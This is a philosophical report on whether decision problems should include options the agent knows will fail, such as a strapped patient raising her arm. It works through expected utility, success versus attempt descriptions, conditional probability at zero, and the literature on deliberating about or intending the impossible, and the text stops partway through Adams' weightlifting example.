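# Should a decision problem include options the agent knows will fail?

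## What is an option, and when is it futile?

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose given what it believes and wants. Its basic unit is the decision problem, which consists of one occasion for choosing and the alternatives whose value the agent compares. Each alternative is an option, and the whole set is the option space. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) divides working out what one ought to do into two stages, listing the options and then ranking them. He points out that philosophers of all kinds have worked hard on the ranking but have largely neglected the listing.

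In roulette, the rules fix which bets a player can place. In other decision problems, someone has to draw up the list of options and decide whether to include those the agent already knows will fail, such as raising an arm that a strap is holding down. Whether including such an option does any harm depends on exactly what the entry describes, even though a sensible agent will presumably pass over it. Explaining why requires some technical background.

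### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates a decision problem with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it. The states are the things outside her control that affect the result, in this case rain or no rain. The outcomes are what she ends up with and cares about: being dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with her hands free. She has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each state. She also assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she prefers it to the others.

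The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the option. In symbols:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × U(O)

Here A is the option, the sum runs over every possible outcome O, U(O) is the utility of that outcome, and Cr(O | A) is the agent's credence in O, supposing she takes A. The walker in the encyclopedia's example has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain, and she rates being wet at 0, being dry and free at 10, and being dry and encumbered at 5. Leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it yields 5 whether or not it rains, so she should take it.

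Decision theorists read the word "supposing" in two ways. On the evidential reading, Cr(O | A) is ordinary conditional credence, roughly how strongly the agent would believe O on learning that A is true. Causal decision theorists instead use her credence in O on the supposition that she were to do A, which leaves out anything that A indicates but doesn't bring about. The two readings lead to different choices in some well-known puzzle cases but to the same choice in most everyday ones.

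Adding the same amount to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option ranks highest. The zero point is therefore a convention, as on the Celsius scale, and a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless.

The formula doesn't limit what can take the place of A. Hedden's example is the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is enormous, but there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about now. So the limits on the list of options have to come from an account of what an option is.

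### The strapped arm

Suppose a hospital patient has a strap across her right arm. Raising that arm would ring a bell, which is worth 10 to her, but the strap will hold, and she is certain that it will. Straining against it hurts and is worth −1. She can also lift her left arm to light a lamp that a nurse may see, which is worth 4 after accounting for the chance that nobody notices. Doing nothing, the null option, is worth 0.

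Written out by states, her problem looks like this:

| | The strap holds (credence 1) | The strap has come loose (credence 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Try to raise the right arm | pain, no bell (−1) | the bell rings (10) |
| Lift the left arm | the lamp lights (4) | the lamp lights (4) |
| Do nothing | nothing happens (0) | nothing happens (0) |

The top row contains the word "try", so it is an attempt description, which leaves open whether the arm goes up. "Raise the right arm" would be a success description, which entails that the aim is achieved. This difference matters, and the two main traditions in decision theory handle it differently.

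### Savage's options and Jeffrey's

The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) modelled an option as a function that assigns to each state the outcome the agent would get in it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, recalls one of Savage's examples, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be bad. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is a function that yields a bigger omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is bad. Each row of the patient's table is a function of this kind.

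"Raise the right arm", read as a success description, does not fit into such a table, because the usual set-up assumes that no state rules out any option, and the state in which the strap holds rules out raising the arm. One could force the row in by writing "the bell rings" in both columns, and Savage's mathematics calls for rows like that. To derive credences and utilities from an agent's preferences, he needed her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that match nothing anyone could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Critics find it hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about such acts, though not everyone thinks the difficulty is serious. Savage's framework has contained impossible entries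 from the start because his theorem requires them, and it would be a mistake to read them as options to choose from.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, did away with the separate categories. In his framework options, states and outcomes are all propositions, things that can be true or false. What marks out an option is that it is, in the words Hedden quotes from him, "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Jeffrey assigned a desirability to every proposition p that the agent thinks possible, by dividing p into the different ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it could be true:

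Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

When p describes something the agent can do, this is the evidential version of expected utility. The probabilities already depend on the option, so Jeffrey did not need states that are independent of what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit can treat a long life as more likely if she quits. In Savage's framework she would have to redescribe the states, for instance as facts about how her body reacts to smoke.

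The patient can make "I try to raise my right arm" true, but not "I raise my right arm", so Jeffrey's definition of an option excludes the second proposition. His ranking also excludes it, because it covers only propositions with a credence above zero. However, people do not sort their options into successes and attempts before they deliberate, so these exclusions do not settle the matter. Pollock notes that the founders of the subject wrote about ordinary actions, such as taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, and that no such action is certain to succeed. He calls the assumption that an agent can perform its actions infallibly "action omnipotence".

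### Four readings of "raise the right arm"

The phrase can mean at least four things: the completed movement, in which the arm goes up; the attempt to move it; the decision to move it; or the motor command sent to the muscles. Normally nobody needs to tell these apart, because they occur together.

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from a person's raising it. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) holds that, in the sense of "can" relevant to decision theory, an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about. With the strap on, no decision available to the patient would make her right arm go up, so the completed movement is impossible for her. The strap does not prevent the other three, so they are what is left over.

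The motor command is the easiest to isolate. Schwarz describes a robot whose decision module sends a signal that normally moves it to the left. If the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way, the robot stays where it is, even though the module sent the signal as usual. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn distinguishes the corresponding signal in a person from the attempt to act. He holds that the person tries to raise her arm, while her brain innervates the muscles. On his view, a worm has no mind and acts by means of nerves and muscles alone.

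A decision differs from an attempt because it can come well before one and can have effects of its own. The patient could decide at noon to raise her arm at one o'clock, then fall asleep before trying. Schwarz observes that someone anxious about a choice may have reason to make a decision just to stop worrying. Some philosophers hold that being certain of failure is an obstacle to deciding, but that obstacle, if it exists, comes from the patient's beliefs, not the strap.

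Clinical reports, as well as intuition, support the claim that an attempt can go on without any movement. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James collected reports of people who had lost all feeling in their limbs. A boy treated by the physician A. Strümpell believed he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held it still. Another patient, when the examiner blocked an intended movement, supposed that the limb had reached the position he meant it to take.

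Brain recordings support this. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* describes an experiment in which two men with tetraplegia from spinal cord injuries attempted a series of grasps, with a force that either stayed constant or ramped up and down. The men could not carry out the movement, but activity in their motor and somatosensory cortex carried information about the timing and strength of the grip they were attempting. *Watch, Imagine, Attempt*, an earlier experiment with two other people with tetraplegia, makes it less likely that the men were only imagining a grasp. It found that watching, imagining and attempting a reaching movement produced overlapping but statistically distinct patterns in motor cortex.

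These findings show little more than that attempting a movement is distinct from making it. James's patients thought they were succeeding, and a person who attempts a grasp at a researcher's request may aim only to comply. Unlike either of them, the strapped patient has an aim that she is certain she will not achieve.

### Futile, worthless, and certain not to be chosen

In this report, an option is futile when the agent is certain that it will not achieve her aim in the present situation. Futility therefore depends on the aim. The patient's straining is futile as a way to ring the bell, but the same effort may succeed if she wants to exercise her shoulder. Futility also depends on what the agent believes. If a porter had unbuckled the strap while she slept, trying to raise her arm would still be a futile option for her, because she would be certain, mistakenly, that it would fail.

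The patient's certainty of failure is an idealisation. As Schwarz notes, many theorists who treat belief as a matter of degree think that nobody should give a credence of exactly 1 to something that could have been otherwise. A real patient might allow one chance in a million that the buckle slips. We set that chance to zero so that, if a futile attempt has any value, the value cannot come from a faint hope of success.

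Neither futility nor worthlessness implies the other. The patient will succeed if she tries to wiggle her toes, but success is worth exactly as much to her as doing nothing, so the option is worthless without being futile. (The zero of the utility scale is a convention, so "worthless" has to mean "no better than the null option".) Trying to raise her right arm is futile whatever it is worth. In the example, the attempt causes her some pain, which is a side effect, meaning any result of an attempt other than the achievement of its aim. The definition doesn't require side effects to be bad, so a futile option can be better than doing nothing.

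Other options would work if chosen, but the agent is certain it will not choose them. The patient could pull the drip out of her right arm with her free left hand. She knows she can, and she is quite sure she won't. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that someone deliberating about an act should not assign any probability to performing it. If they are right, the patient could hardly be certain that she won't pull out the drip while she is deliberating about it. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott defends the opposite view, that an agent can have credences about acts it is currently considering.

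If Elliott is right, there is a formal reason why people confuse this case with futility. The patient gives credence zero to both "I pull out the drip" and "I raise my right arm", and Jeffrey's ranking omits them both. But she leaves the drip in because of what she wants, whereas a strap holds her arm down. The zeros alone don't distinguish an option she rejects from one she doesn't have.

Keeping "raise the right arm" on the patient's list could distort the decision problem, either because the option is wrongly ranked best or because it changes how the other options compare. The option could also be worth including for its side effects, if straining to raise the arm helped her in a way that lying still would not. Even a harmless option takes some time and effort to consider. This matters little to a patient with three options, but Jeffrey once described a marksman adjusting his aim to the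 wind, who by Schwarz's reckoning is choosing among thousands of ways of holding the rifle. An agent in that position may not be able to consider everything it could try, let alone everything it is certain would fail.

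## What goes wrong when a certain failure is listed as a success?

Calculating an option's expected utility involves supposing that the agent takes it. If the option is described as succeeding at something, this means supposing that she succeeds, so every outcome in which she tries and fails has a probability of zero. As Hedden explains, the disutility of failing is then multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the result, however bad failing would be.

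This happens whether failure is certain or only possible. Cases where it is only possible are easier to think about, and most published examples are of that kind.

### Doubtful successes

Pollock imagines choosing between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can only get there by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. That chance should affect his decision, but it doesn't change the expected value of going to the movie, which is an average over only the outcomes in which he goes. Suppose the movie is worth 10 to him, the book 6, and a wasted wait at the bus stop 0 (the numbers are not Pollock's). "Go to the movie" then has an expected value of 10, which is higher than the book's 6, but "try to go to the movie" has an expected value of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Pollock notes that practical decision analysts simply replace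 "go" with "try to go", so that the uncertainty is about what the action will lead to, not whether he can perform it.

The problem arises even for simple movements, not just for actions with many steps, such as a trip to the movies. In an example from Pollock, someone offers a person $10 for wiggling her left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed but may have recovered by then. Under success descriptions, the right finger is worth $100 and the left $10, so she should choose the right even if recovery is very unlikely. Under attempt descriptions, the right finger is worth $100 times the probability that she will be able to move it, so she should choose it only if that probability is above 0.1. The left finger is worth $10 either way, because she is sure she can move it. The two descriptions agree when success is certain, which is why decision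 theorists can usually list ordinary actions in their tables without going wrong.

In Hedden's example, Raging Creek, a hiker, Jane, reaches a fast-flowing creek that is mid-thigh deep. She can ford it (which here entails getting across), look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility, since she could then carry on without a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can do it. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. She is in no position to know that she can, and it would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying out of the water. Unlike the strapped patient, Jane would in fact succeed, so the error would not be prevented by a rule that the list may contain only things the agent is really able to do.

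Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, takes the description apart. "Jane fords the creek" is roughly the conjunction of "Jane tries to ford the creek" and "Jane is strong enough to ford it", and only the first is up to her. Anyone who begins the calculation by supposing the conjunction takes her strength for granted along with her effort, and her strength is the very thing she is unsure about. (Hedden presents the case as a counterexample to definitions of an option by Jeffrey and by David Lewis, a defender of causal decision theory. Schwarz thinks this misreads them. Lewis also required an agent's options to cover all the possibilities between them, and no option of Jane's could cover the possibility that she is too weak.)

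### Credit for not being paralysed

Describing an option as a success can also make it score better for reasons unrelated to its aim. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz is fairly sure that he could raise his arms, but he allows a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working, and another that he is a brain in a vat with no arms. He would hate either to be true. If "I raise my arms" is on his list of options, it will probably score better than keeping them down simply because it rules those possibilities out, even though not wanting to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms.

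Suppose he has a credence of 0.01 that he is paralysed. Being paralysed has a value of −1,000, and the effort of raising his arms has a value of −1. "Raise my arms" scores −1, because if he raises them, he is not paralysed. Resting would tell him nothing about whether he is paralysed, so it scores 0.01 × −1,000 = −10. So raising his arms wrongly appears to be 9 better than resting, although it would do nothing for him. "Try to raise my arms" scores −11, which is 1 less than resting because of the effort.

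Schwarz points out that this problem affects causal decision theory as well as evidential decision theory, which gives an act credit for being good news. A causal theorist considers what would happen if he raised his arms, and in every such situation he is able to raise them. His credence in paralysis is therefore zero on that supposition, as it is for an evidential theorist.

### The strapped arm

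The hospital patient's problem is a case of the same kind, with failure pushed to the limit. Let q be her credence that the strap holds, and keep the earlier values: 10 for the bell, −1 for straining, 4 for the lamp and 0 for doing nothing. Her arm can go up only if the strap has come loose, so "raise the right arm" scores 10 at every q below 1 and beats the lamp every time. The attempt scores

EU(try) = (1 − q) × 10 + q × (−1) = 10 − 11q

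The attempt is worth more than the lamp, which has a value of 4, only when q is below 6/11, or about 0.55. When q is above 10/11, or about 0.91, the attempt is worse than doing nothing, and at q = 1 it is worth −1, the least of all the options.

| Credence that the strap holds | Raise the right arm | Try to raise the right arm | Lift the left arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7.25 | 4 |
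| 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 0.999999 | 10 | about −1 | 4 |
| 1 | no value, or 10 | −1 | 4 |

The gap between the second column and the third is 11q, the probability of failure times the difference in value between success and failure. A success description therefore does little harm when failure is unlikely or barely matters. Schwarz makes a similar point about someone deciding whether to eat a berry from a bush. Strictly, "I eat a berry" rules out the possibility that the person has just become paralysed, but allowing for that possibility would hardly ever change the advice. The gap is largest when failure is certain, so the success description inflates an option's score most when the option is worst.

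Pollock rejects keeping the success description and multiplying its value by the chance of success, because trying can have drawbacks even when it fails. A person who fails to move a boulder with a pry bar has still spent the energy and may have pulled a muscle in his back. For the patient, this method gives 10 × (1 − q), which leaves out the pain and wrongly ranks the attempt above the lamp when q is between 6/11 and 0.6. At q = 0.58, for example, the attempt scores 4.2, just above the lamp's 4, but is really worth 3.62. At q = 1 the method gives 0, which ranks a painful, pointless effort level with lying still.

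### When success has a credence of zero

The last row of the table contains an oddity, which comes from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0

If the patient is certain that the strap will hold, her credence in "I raise my right arm" is zero. Her credence that the bell rings, given that she raises the arm, would then be 0/0, which is undefined. Jeffrey's formula uses this ratio, so his ranking omits the success description at q = 1. The description then has no value, not even a low one, so she cannot compare it with the lamp. If she allows a one-in-a-million chance that the buckle slips, the score is 10 again.

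This gap would be a poor filter against impossible entries. It lets through anything with even the slightest chance of success. It also excludes too much, since it treats pulling out the drip the same way as an impossible entry.

Critics also object to the ratio for reasons unrelated to strapped arms. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that many conditional probabilities have obvious values even where the ratio is undefined. Someone who learns that a die landed odd has zero credence that it landed even, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1. Similarly, if a point is chosen at random from the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, the probability that it lies on the equator is zero, because the equator has no area. But the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, is surely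 1/2. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic and defining ordinary probability in terms of it.

Many theorists hold that nobody should be completely certain of something that could have been otherwise. If they are right, the zeros never arise. Hájek objects that anyone who updates on evidence in the standard way becomes certain of that evidence, and so gives a credence of zero to whatever contradicts it. Who is right makes little difference in the patient's case. If her credence has to stay slightly below 1, the success description scores 10.

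Causal decision theorists can score the act even at q = 1. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes one way, using an imaging function. This function takes a possible world (a complete way things might be) and returns probabilities for the worlds that would result from the act. It assigns probability 1 to the act's occurring, on the ground that doing something would certainly bring about a world in which one does it. The strap holds in every world the patient considers possible, but the function maps those worlds to ones in which her arm is up, perhaps because the buckle has slipped. The bell rings in these worlds, so the act scores 10.

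The score need not be exactly 10. It could be far lower if the nearest way for her arm to go up involved tearing both the strap and her shoulder. But it would still be the value of something she is certain won't happen. The assumption behind the function is sensible for acts within an agent's power, but she can't raise her right arm.

### Four repairs

The most direct repair is to strike the entry out. That leaves the patient with the lamp at 4 and doing nothing at 0, and she lifts her left arm, as she should. But a rule that removes only certain failures is too narrow, because at one chance in a million the entry returns with its 10. Hedden's response to Raging Creek is broader: an agent's options should exclude anything she thinks she might try and fail to do. The broader rule deals with Jane, but it can remove too much if nothing replaces what it removes. When q is 0.1 the patient should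 go for the bell, since the attempt is worth 8.9, and she cannot if the only line about her right arm has gone. (Hedden does supply a replacement, in the form of decisions.)

Sandgren and Williamson propose, within causal decision theory, that a rational agent gives no weight in deliberation to outcomes she takes to violate the laws of nature. If the patient likewise gave no weight to the ringing bell, "raise the right arm" would have no outcome left to average, and the effect would be much the same as deleting the option.

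A second repair is to stipulate a value. Pollock assigns 0 to actions that an agent has no chance of even trying to perform. That number has a meaning in his theory, which measures how much an action adds to what the agent would get by doing nothing. Using it in the ordinary formula would be a mistake, because the zero there is only a convention. If we subtract 5 from all the patient's utilities, which should make no difference, the lamp is worth −1, doing nothing −5 and straining −6, so an option with a stipulated value of 0 ranks highest. Even the value of doing nothing would be too high for the patient's attempt, because she is able to strain against the strap and it would hurt.

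Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek does, fills the gap in the mathematics but brings back the wrong answer. Given that the patient raises her arm, the bell rings with probability 1, so the success description scores 10 at every q, including q = 1. This is no objection to Hájek, who is explaining what conditional probability is and does not propose a way to list options.

The remaining repair is to redescribe the option as an attempt. This gives the right score at every value of q, and nobody has to decide where serious doubt ends and certainty begins. Hájek's proposal is still useful for scoring an option that the agent has but is certain to reject. If the patient is sure that she won't even try, her credence in "I try to raise my right arm" is zero too, and the ratio is again undefined. But if conditional probability is basic, as Hájek proposes, her credence in pain given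 that she tries can still be 1, and the attempt scores −1.

Redescribing the options can also leave a smaller version of the original problem. Schwarz imagines an agent who suspects that a demon will strike her down if it detects that she is about to decide to turn left. That seems a good reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would act before she completed the decision, so if we suppose that she does decide to turn left, nothing strikes her, and the danger drops out of the calculation. Unless the new description picks out something the agent is sure she can do, the same problem will recur one step earlier.

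### The empty cell in Savage's table

Savage's way of setting out a decision leads almost directly to describing the option as an attempt, because a row called "raise the right arm" needs an outcome in the column where the strap holds. Entering "the bell rings" would give the row a score of 10 whatever the patient believes about the strap, making it one of the impossible rows that his theorem requires but nobody can choose. If the cell is left blank, the calculation at q = 1 depends entirely on the missing entry. The only other entry available is what would happen if she went ahead while the strap held, which is that she would strain and it would hurt. With that entry, the row describes trying to raise the arm, even if it is still labelled "raise the right arm".

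In Pollock's example of an evening out, too, the only accurate entry for "go to the movie" in the strike column is waiting for a bus that doesn't come. Jeffrey's framework has no such cell to fill in, so people may not notice that an option has been described as a success unless they check it against his requirement that an option be within the agent's power.

At q = 1, the score of 10 for "raise the right arm" consists of −1 for the attempt and 11 added by the description. The 11 points cause all of the distortion, moving the option from last place to first. The −1 is accurate, because straining against the strap would hurt. With a score of −1, the option would leave the lamp at 4 and doing nothing at 0, since the formula scores each row separately, and the patient would lift her left arm just as she would if nobody had mentioned the right one. This assumes that she can try to raise an arm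 while certain that it will not move, which some philosophers deny.

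## Can an agent deliberate about, decide on or try what it is certain will fail?

Straining against the strap can score −1 only if the hospital patient can try to raise her right arm while certain that it will stay down. If she can't, trying to raise it is no more an option for her than raising it, so there is no attempt to list. People normally deliberate and then decide before they act, and her certainty might interfere with these steps too. Some philosophers who accept that she can try to raise her arm deny that she can rationally deliberate about raising it or decide to raise it.

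### Two doors, one of them locked

In a 1983 book on free will, Peter van Inwagen wrote that everyone who had thought about deliberation agreed that nobody can deliberate about doing something without believing it is possible. He illustrated this with a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. It is hard to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by.

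*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) quotes Dana Nelkin, who thinks the man in this case can deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open, or even which door to decide to open. Describing the options as attempts, which corrected the arithmetic in Pollock's bus example, therefore also gives the man something he can sensibly deliberate about.

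Levy argues in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* that van Inwagen is wrong, so the agreement van Inwagen reported is not complete. Philosophers who accept some version of the claim disagree about what a deliberator has to believe. Most of them were writing about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A determinist thinks only one of her alternatives can come about but doesn't know which, so every choice she makes looks rather like the room with two doors. Philosophers who think she can deliberate anyway need conditions for deliberation that she meets and the man in the room does not.

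Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, starts with a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker assumes that he would take either branch if he chose to, and not otherwise. Kapitan calls this the presumption of efficacy and argues that it isn't enough for deliberation. Nadia, entering an ice cream shop, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes chocolate, expects it to give her a horrible rash, and believes that this will cause her not to choose it. She takes it as settled that she won't eat it, so she doesn't deliberate about it. Kapitan therefore adds a presumption of contingency, which requires a deliberator to assume that her beliefs imply neither that she will do the act nor that she won't.

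Derk Pereboom's conditions, which Caruso defends, are similar. His openness condition requires that an agent not be certain that she will do the act or that she won't, and that she not believe that doing it conflicts with anything she is treating as settled. His efficacy condition requires her to believe that if deliberation led her to judge the act best, she would, under normal conditions, do it on that basis. The man in the room satisfies the openness condition, because for all he knows he will leave by the left door. He fails the efficacy condition, because he knows that judging the locked door best would not get him through it. Caruso argues that a determinist can satisfy both, since she can still believe that her deliberation will make a difference to what she does. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom doesn't explain why deliberation is irrational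 in one scenario and appropriate in the other.

The strapped patient's case doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved, because she knows which of her options is unavailable. The table shows how the two kinds of condition apply to her case and the others.

| Alternative | Do the agent's beliefs leave it open? | Does the agent expect that choosing it would bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker takes the left path | Yes | Yes |
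| The man leaves by the left door | Yes | He can't tell |
| Nadia eats chocolate ice cream | No | Yes |
| The patient pulls out her drip | No | Yes |
| The patient raises her right arm | No | No |
| The patient tries to raise her right arm | Yes, until she makes up her mind | Yes, if she can try at all |

The openness condition, like Jeffrey's ranking, treats raising the arm and pulling out the drip alike. The efficacy condition is needed to distinguish them, because the drip would come out if the patient chose to pull it.

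Pereboom's term "settled" can also apply when the patient allows one chance in a million that the buckle slips. He counts a proposition as settled for an agent who believes it and disregards any doubt she still has. If the patient disregards that chance, she cannot rationally deliberate about raising her arm, even though her credence in success is slightly above zero.

Requiring a belief in efficacy may ask too much of ordinary people. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, describes James, who is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no belief about whether either street is open. He just assumes that both are and hopes for the best, which is not irrational. Chevarie-Cossette therefore requires only that the deliberator not believe that deciding on the act would fail to produce it. James meets this weaker requirement, but the patient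 does not, because she believes that the strap would keep her arm down even if she decided to raise it.

All these conditions concern what the agent has in mind at the time. Kapitan imagines a Mr Hawkins, who decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three, forgets, and at two o'clock starts deliberating about playing golf at three. A patient who wakes up and briefly forgets the strap can likewise wonder whether to ring the bell, but once she remembers the strap, she can only wonder whether to try to ring it.

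### Acts one is sure to reject

People are often certain they won't do something only because they have considered it and seen how badly it would turn out. This makes Nadia's case awkward, because if people can't deliberate about acts they are certain they won't do, it might seem that they should also leave those acts off the list of options.

Gary Drescher made this point in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines an agent in a simulated world where everything is fixed in advance. The agent has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, so it moves right. Its reasoning about moving left ensures that it never does so.

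A commenter in the online discussion *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem*, paraphrasing Drescher, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A person reasons that she is rational and so never walks into the street when she can see traffic, and that on all hundred past occasions she has not. She concludes that traffic cannot possibly hit her, so she may as well cross, and she is hit. She had stayed out of the street only because she expected to be hurt if she crossed, and once she uses her record to rule out being hurt, she no longer has that reason to stay out.

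The same commenter distinguishes what is impossible because of a known fact about the rest of the world from what is impossible because it would result from an action the agent will never take. The strap is an example of the first kind. It holds the patient's arm down whatever she thinks about raising it, so she can delete the completed movement from her list without undermining her reason for deleting it. But her certainty that she won't pull out the drip depends on what she expects to happen if she does, so she shouldn't treat the resulting injury as impossible merely because she is sure she will avoid it. Once she has rejected pulling out the drip, she doesn't have to reconsider it at every choice, as long as she remembers why she rejected it.

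### Deciding to do what one believes impossible

Chevarie-Cossette argues that a person cannot rationally decide to do what she believes she cannot do. Because deliberation aims at a decision, he expects limits on deciding to apply to deliberating too. He compares "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot" with "It's raining, but I don't know it is". Both seem wrong in much the same way, although neither is a contradiction. In his view, the first seems wrong because decisions exist largely to help people plan and coordinate with one another. Someone who decides to swim when she believes she can't has an imaginary plan, and nobody else can rely on it.

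Michael Bratman made a condition of this kind central to his theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He holds that a rational agent's intentions should be consistent with her beliefs, meaning that she could carry out all her plans together if those beliefs were true. The condition has a practical purpose in the patient's case. If she planned to ring the bell at one o'clock, she could plan on the nurse coming when it rang, and she would have no need to light the lamp. If the bell then stayed silent, as she believes it will, those plans would leave her without help.

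Buckwalter, Rose and Turri's *Impossible Intentions* opens with a passage from Elizabeth Anscombe about someone who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. The example is compatible with Bratman's condition if the condition is about what people can rationally intend and the example is about what they can intend at all. But few people would call the prisoner's resolve a mistake. One reason may be that he can partly succeed. Each further hour of silence may help his comrades even if he talks in the end, and his resolve helps him get through it. When the patient decides to raise an arm, no such partial success is possible, because the arm either rises far enough to ring the bell or it doesn't.

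It is not always clear whether someone in the prisoner's position has made a decision at all. Pollock reports that Terry Connolly asked him whether an addicted smoker can literally decide to stop smoking, or only says that he has. If deciding can fail in this way, the option "decide to raise my right arm" may not be available to the patient either, even though the strap does not affect her ability to decide.

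### The toxin puzzle

The best-known argument that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

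She can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon she will already have been paid the million dollars or not, and that drinking will then bring her only a day of illness. She therefore expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink while expecting that. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would punish her for not drinking. He concludes that reasons for having an intention are not enough to produce it, because intentions depend on reasons for doing the thing intended.

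The toxin case differs from the strap case because the person can drink the toxin and is certain only that she will not choose to, as the patient is with the drip. For a closer match to the strap, suppose the billionaire offers the patient a million dollars for intending at noon to raise her right arm at one o'clock. She has nothing against raising it, since she would like to ring the bell, so the obstacle in Kavka's puzzle is gone. If she still can't form the intention, the reason must be her belief that the arm won't move. She could easily intend to *try* to raise it at one o'clock, but the offer requires her to intend to raise it.

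Chevarie-Cossette has a similar case about deliberation. An eccentric dean promises to offer a candidate a job if he first deliberates about whether to accept it. The candidate could then have good reason to deliberate, but Chevarie-Cossette thinks there would still be some irrationality in the deliberation itself. He compares this to the difference between having good reason to play Monopoly and playing it well. So even if the patient would benefit from deciding to raise her arm, it doesn't follow that the decision would be rational.

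### Do people ascribe impossible intentions?

Philosophers in this dispute rely heavily on intuitions about these cases, and Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether people outside philosophy share them. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five short stories, several adapted from the philosophical literature. The characters were a captured military operative facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowned swimmer, a heroin addict resisting his cravings, a physicist working on a proof, and a man whose broken-down car was blocking an angry neighbour. In one version of each story, the character believed that the task was impossible and said something like "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." In the other, the character believed that it was possible.

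Participants rated statements about the character from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that the character intended to do the task received an average rating of 6.32 when the character thought the task was possible. When the character thought it was impossible, the average was 5.25, still well above the midpoint of 4.

Participants might have been repeating what the character said. The second experiment tested this with the physicist, Sabrina. Some of its 290 participants chose between saying that she did or did not intend to solve the proof, and others chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". A third experiment, with 140 participants, used the second pair of answers but added that Sabrina had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof. The table gives the number who said that she intended to solve it.

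| Answers offered | Sabrina believes it is impossible | Sabrina believes it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Does or does not intend | 62 of 66 (94%) | 77 of 77 (100%) |
| Actually intends, or only tells herself so | 32 of 69 (46%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| The same answers, after she cancels her other work | 49 of 60 (82%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |

When participants could say that Sabrina was fooling herself, about half did. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that these participants were being charitable, and wouldn't attribute an irrational intention to her until they had better evidence. The third experiment fits that explanation, but someone who privately thought there was a chance of success would also cancel all their other work. The experimenters excluded participants who got Sabrina's belief wrong, but they acknowledge that people find it hard to accept that anything in a story is completely impossible.

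In earlier work, the same three researchers found that people would say a man intended to drink a toxic chemical even when they denied that he had any good reason to. So the everyday concept of intention seems looser than Kavka's argument requires. This doesn't show that such intentions are rational, and Buckwalter and colleagues say their results leave that question open.

The first experiment also asked whether the character had *decided* to do the task, and the average rating in the impossible version was 5.44. This seems to conflict with the claim in Holguín and Lederman (2024), *Trying without fail*, that someone who is certain she can't push a wall over cannot naturally say that she has decided to push it over. The wording of the stories may explain the difference, since every character announced "I will", which gives a listener some reason to say that the character has decided. It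 may also matter that resisting torture or a craving goes on for a long time and leaves room for hope. None of the stories was about a single, physically blocked movement.

### Can Sue try to lift 1,000 pounds?

Fred Adams argues that trying, which seems to demand less than deciding, is subject to the same limit. In his example, Sue knows that she can't lift a 1,000-pound weight unaided. Adams holds that she cannot try to lift it as long as she believes that lifting it is impossible, although trying doesn't require success.

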